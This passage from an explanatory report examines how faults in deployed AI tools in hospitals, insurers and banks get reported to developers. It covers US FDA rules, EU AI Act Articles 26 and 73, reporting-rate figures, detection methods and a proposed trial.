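The insurer can improve its chances when it negotiates the contract. It could require the developer to acknowledge fault reports within a few days, state which versions are faulty and warn other customers. The warning would help patients most but is probably the hardest term to get, because companies don't like telling customers about faults in their products. RSM, a network of accounting and consulting firms, writes that the AI Act is already reshaping such contracts across Europe, though RSM benefits if clients believe this.

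### Medical devices in the United States

American hospitals must report some faults in medical devices. If a device may have contributed to a death, the hospital has ten working days to tell both the manufacturer and the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After a serious injury, it normally must tell only the manufacturer. The ten days start when any of the hospital's medical staff learns of the event, so if a nurse tells nobody, the hospital can break the rule without its managers knowing.

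Manufacturers have wider reporting duties than hospitals. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if they need to act quickly to protect public health. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

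No one would therefore have to report the draft note from which the ward nurse deleted a discontinued blood thinner, because nobody was hurt and the note-writing tool is probably not a medical device. In 2016 Congress narrowed that category to exclude software for hospital administration, most electronic records, and some decision support that lets a clinician check the basis for its advice. A sepsis alert is harder to classify, because a nurse may see the score without being able to check how the software reached it.

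Claims tools and credit models are not medical devices, and American banks and insurers have no similar duty to report wrong outputs. Banks must tell their regulator within 36 hours about a serious computer-security incident, but that rule does not cover a credit model that misjudges self-employed applicants.

### Patient safety organisations

A hospital can also send the nurse's report to a patient safety organisation, which could notice that three hospitals have the same problem. A 2005 law makes the material that a hospital prepares for such an organisation privileged, so with a few exceptions a patient's lawyer cannot obtain it or use it in court. The privilege does not cover the medical record or documents that the hospital keeps for other purposes.

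The privilege lets hospitals be frank about their own mistakes, but it also restricts what they can tell the developer. The law has an exception for sharing privileged material with makers of FDA-regulated products, but this is little help with a note-writing tool. A hospital can avoid this problem by sending the developer only the facts, such as the software version and the wrong line in the note, and keeping its analysis of who did what for the patient safety organisation.

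### Articles 26 and 73 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require deployers to report faults in high-risk systems once the postponed rules apply, in December 2027 or, for medical devices, August 2028. Under Article 26 of the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, a deployer that has reason to think a system may put people at risk even when staff follow the instructions must stop using it and tell the developer or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. This applies even if nobody has been harmed, so one nurse's report could be enough. But a hospital that depends on the system has a motive to call the fault a known limitation, because it would otherwise have to stop using the system.

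After a serious incident, a deployer must also immediately tell the developer, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as a fault that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the developer does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer must file the report in the developer's place.

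Under Article 73, the developer must report the incident to the authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. It has two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a breach that affects people across several countries. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which would prevent evidence from disappearing after 30 days.

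These duties are narrower than they look. The AI Act covers only faults that lead to serious harm, whereas the EU's law on medical devices also covers faults that might have done so. The Commission's draft counts a breach of fundamental rights only if it is significant and large in scale. Its example is a credit model that excludes people with names from a certain region. Wrongly refusing one applicant would not qualify, and the treatment of the self-employed applicants in the loan officer's complaint probably would not either.

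Medical devices and many systems built by financial firms already come under other EU reporting rules, so Article 73 covers only their breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries and service failures are reported to other authorities on other forms. The Commission's draft guidance also excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, which could leave out many incidents. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices in the United States and found that problems with how people used them were the most common trigger for recalls. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still lists the guidance as a draft, so the Commission could change it.

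Deployers must inform developers "where relevant" about faults below the threshold of a serious incident. Developers must collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime, which may include data from deployers. Most of what staff notice would have to reach developers this way, but these rules set no deadline and do not entitle the hospital to an answer.

| Route | What it covers | Time allowed | Would it cover the wrong medicine list? |
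|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's support desk | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the contract says | Yes |
| Hospital's device reports (US) | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days | No |
| Patient safety organisation (US) | Anything the hospital chooses to send | None | Yes |
| Deployer's duty, Article 26 (EU) | Risks and serious incidents in high-risk systems | Without undue delay, or 24 hours under the draft guidance | Only if the tool is high-risk, and not before 2027 |
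| Developer's duty, Article 73 (EU) | Serious incidents in high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | No, because nobody came to harm |

### Silencing clauses, lawsuits and forms

Some software contracts have forbidden customers to discuss a product's faults. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and a 2020 rule that put it into effect stop developers of health-record software certified to federal standards from restricting what users say about its usability, its security or their experience of using it. Developers may still protect some trade secrets, but not from a government agency, accreditor or patient safety organisation receiving a report about a danger to patients.

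The rule does not single out AI, so whether it covers an AI tool depends on the product. It most likely covers a sepsis score that appears inside a certified records system. It does not cover a separate note-writing tool from a company that has no certified product. It also appears not to cover an AI add-on that the records company sells but has not certified, because the government described the ban as applying to certified software. The rule binds only developers, so a hospital's own confidentiality policy can still stop its nurses from speaking out. Banks and insurers have no equivalent rule.

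Employers also fear lawsuits. A letter telling a developer that 15% of denials were wrong proves that the insurer knew, and a patient's lawyer could use it against the insurer. Lawmakers have tried to reduce this fear. American law generally keeps a hospital's device reports out of private lawsuits. The European Commission's form for incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An insurer that writes to a support desk has no such assurance. The developer also has reason to be cautious, because its reply could become evidence too.

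Even a willing employer has to describe the same fault differently to each recipient. In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that two federal agencies agree on common definitions of harm for American hospitals. Both accepted, but OIG's public tracker still lists the recommendation as unimplemented. The FDA sorts device reports into deaths, injuries and malfunctions, and a model that has slowly become less accurate for elderly patients does not fit easily into any of them. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) includes a form for reports under Article 73 and describes an effort to align with a reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The form is for developers, so a nurse's manager would not fill it in.

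Reports of many faults also go no further than the employer because someone has already dealt with the problem. According to Fierce Healthcare, one reason hospitals gave the inspector general for not investigating a harmful event was that they knew the cause immediately and had fixed it. If the cause was in the software, other hospitals that use it still have the fault.

### How many reports get through

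The best figures on what hospitals pass on concern patient harm in general. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals made five of 15 required reports. With so few events, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

Hospitals reported four of the nine infections that a federal programme tracks, but only one of the eight events that states wanted reported. Two events fell into both groups. Of the seven events they did not report to states, two left patients with permanent harm and two contributed to deaths. Some staff had misjudged the criteria. One hospital, for example, thought a patient had arrived with an infection that began more than three days after admission. Others could not tell whether they had reported an event, and the inspector general counted those events as unreported.

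Hospitals passed on seven (9%) of the other 79 recorded events, which no rule required them to report. This is probably the more useful figure for AI. It leaves out anything they sent to patient safety organisations, because the privilege prevented the inspector general from counting it.

Most AI devices in these studies had no reports in the FDA's public database, and a few products accounted for many of the reports. Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices with the database and found 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 reports about 36 of 691 devices, and none about the other 95%. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* adds that some of the larger totals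 come from manufacturers that reported their own small problems. One maker of radiotherapy software did so more than 90 times. A device may therefore have many reports because its manufacturer is conscientious.

Many of the reports contain too little information to be useful. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 (25%) and could not tell in another 148 (34%). Babic and colleagues found that no report in their sample gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. They also found that 73% lacked information on whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices generally. The database listed two deaths, but neither was attributed to the device in the text of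 the report.

The database also does not record how often people use each device. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters special report, describes a navigation system for sinus surgery. In the roughly three years before the system's maker added AI, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has received many more since. Without a count of operations, nobody can tell whether the software made the product worse, surgeons used it in more operations, or they became quicker to report problems.

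### A rough estimate of what arrives

For a fault to reach a developer, someone must notice it, report it, investigate it and tell the developer. The calculation below starts with 1,000 harmful answers from an AI tool. The share that passes each step is an assumption, and three of the shares are based on the hospital figures.

| Step | Assumed share | Basis | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff notice | 50% | A guess | 500 |
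| Staff report | 28% | Chosen so that staff report 14% of all faults, as with harm in the 2012 hospital study | 140 |
| Employer investigates | 35% | 17 of 48 recorded events | 49 |
| Employer tells an outside body | 9% | 7 of the 79 events that hospitals were free to keep to themselves | 4 |

0.50 × 0.28 × 0.35 × 0.09 ≈ 0.0044

About one fault in 230 would reach anyone outside. The last figure may be too low, because hospitals are probably more willing to complain to a supplier they pay than to write to a regulator. The first figure could be far too high for a tool whose errors are hard to see.

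Improving any one step by half would increase the number of reports that arrive by half, but some steps have much more room to improve. If staff noticed every problem, the number would only double. If employers forwarded every report they had investigated, it would rise from 4 to 49. That change would also take the least effort, because employers have already done the investigating and would not need to persuade more staff to speak up.

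A developer may not need many reports to learn of a fault. Suppose the same fault occurs 1,000 times across all its customers, and each occurrence has a 0.44% chance of being reported to the developer. The chance that the developer hears of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0044)^1000, or about 99%. If the fault occurs only 50 times, the chance is about 20%, though it would be about 92% if employers forwarded everything they investigated. The true chances are lower, because the occurrences may cluster at one hospital that reports nothing, and because a support desk may dismiss a single report. A developer can therefore expect to hear about its common faults, many of which it may already know, and to miss the uncommon ones.

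### Whether staff would find what developers miss

Staff reports are useful partly because little is known about many AI tools before people use them. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, writes that clinical performance studies were available for only 505 of 903 AI devices when the FDA cleared them. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes another study, in which 60 of 950 devices were the subject of 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. So some faults that the manufacturer's tests and the regulator's review missed do appear soon after launch. These figures do not show who found the faults, and the manufacturers may have found many themselves.

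Staff also see enough cases to come across rare faults. Suppose a note-writing tool makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 summaries. A doctor who audits 200 random summaries a month would need about 12 years, or 30,000 summaries, to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. If 500 clerks each read 20 summaries a day, one of them would read a summary containing it about once a day. With the noticing and reporting rates assumed above, somebody would report it about once a week.

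The best counterargument is that many AI faults can't be seen in any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives every one of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is badly wrong, but a doctor who sees one healthy patient with a score of 80% has no reason to suspect a fault, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. It is just as hard for ward staff to spot a tool that works well overall but poorly for one ethnic group.

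Staff also ignore bad tools instead of reporting them. Babic and colleagues describe emergency doctors who find a triage tool useless and stop looking at it. Nobody would call that a malfunction, so neither the manufacturer nor the FDA would hear of it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* reports that, with devices in general, staff often fail to connect the harm with the device or do not know how to report it.

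Some reports would also be wrong. Many of the malfunctions reported for the glucose monitor were users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A developer that receives a thousand such complaints has to pay people to sort them, and may decide not to read any. But a mistake that many users make is often a fault in the design, and a developer that tests its product only with trained staff would not discover it.

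Staff reports would probably reveal some failures that developers miss, mostly where an employee knows a fact that contradicts the output or sees the tool used for something it cannot do. They are unlikely to reveal missed cases, gradual loss of accuracy or unfairness to a group. But two reports in the database were enough to describe a fault that could kill someone. They are the only two about a platform for monitoring patients remotely, and both concern emergency alerts that did not reach the people who should have received them.

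### Other ways to find faults

A deployer can look for faults without waiting for a report. It can test a tool on its own past records before use (local validation), use software to monitor for changes in inputs and outputs, pay experts to audit a random sample, or study customers' complaints and appeals.

| Method | Finds best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | Outputs that contradict what an employee knows; use for the wrong purpose; rare but obvious mistakes | Missed cases, error rates, unfairness to a group |
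| Local validation | Poor fit with local patients or customers; a badly set threshold | Faults that arrive with a later update; problems in the procedure around the tool |
| Automated monitoring | Sudden changes, such as a jump in denials or overrides | Faults present from the first day; wrong answers that look normal |
| Audit of a random sample | How often the tool is wrong, including errors nobody protests | Very rare mistakes |
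| Appeals and complaints | Wrong refusals; confusing letters and procedures | Harm that people do not know about or do not contest |

Local validation is the best of these for the sepsis alert, because no nurse could have counted the cases it missed. It works less well for a credit score, because the bank can't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It also goes out of date. If the developer updates the tool in May, a test from January no longer applies, and the hospital's earliest warning comes from the nurse who sees the first odd medicine list in June.

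Automated monitoring is fast and cheap to run once someone has built it, but it detects only the problems it was designed to look for. The insurer's claims tool denied a steady 4,000 claims a month, so an alarm set to detect changes in that number would not have gone off, even though the tool was wrong 15% of the time.

Customers have the strongest motive to object, but they can do so only if they know something went wrong. Hospitals disclosed only about a third of harmful events to the affected patients, according to Periop Leader (2025). Appeals also arrive weeks after the decision.

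A random audit measures common errors much better than staff reports do. The doctors at the insurer checked 200 files to measure a fault that the reviewer's nine cases could only suggest, but they did so because she had complained. If an organisation can afford only occasional audits, reports are a good way to choose when to do one and which cases to include.

### A study that could settle it

None of these studies measured how many faults staff found before the developer did. A trial could measure this by recruiting, say, 40 hospitals that use the same note-writing tool and picking 20 at random. Staff at those 20 would get an on-screen button for reporting a bad draft, a named person who replies, and a promise that the hospital will forward every confirmed fault. The other 20 would carry on as usual.

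Before the trial starts, the developer would give an independent body a dated list of every fault it knows about, then add to it each month. Doctors at each of the 40 hospitals would compare 200 random drafts with the patients' records. Checking all 8,000 drafts would take about 670 hours at five minutes each. A panel that does not know who found each fault would then group the duplicates and rate how dangerous each fault is.

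The main result would be the number of serious faults that staff reported before they appeared on the developer's list. The doctors' sample would show what share of errors staff had reported, and a comparison of the two groups of hospitals would show how much the button and the replies had helped. The overlap between staff reports and the doctors' sample also allows an estimate of the faults that nobody found. Suppose the doctors find 40 distinct faults at the hospitals with the button, staff there report 30, and 12 are on both lists. Staff found 12 of the doctors' 40, or 30%. If they were equally good at finding all the others, their 30 faults are 30% of the total:

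40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two groups together would have found 58 faults, leaving 42 undiscovered. The real number of undiscovered faults would probably be higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap between their lists too large.

If nearly all the serious faults that staff reported were already on the developer's list, hospitals would do better to spend the money on audits and press the developer to publish the list. If a fifth or more were new, developers would have a strong reason to change how their support desks respond to reports. The result would apply only to note-writing tools, whose errors a nurse can check against the patient. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with tools such as credit scores, where staff have much less information for spotting errors.

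The hardest part would be getting the developer's list, since few companies would willingly write down every known fault and give it to outsiders. Hospitals that buy as a group could require the list in the contract.
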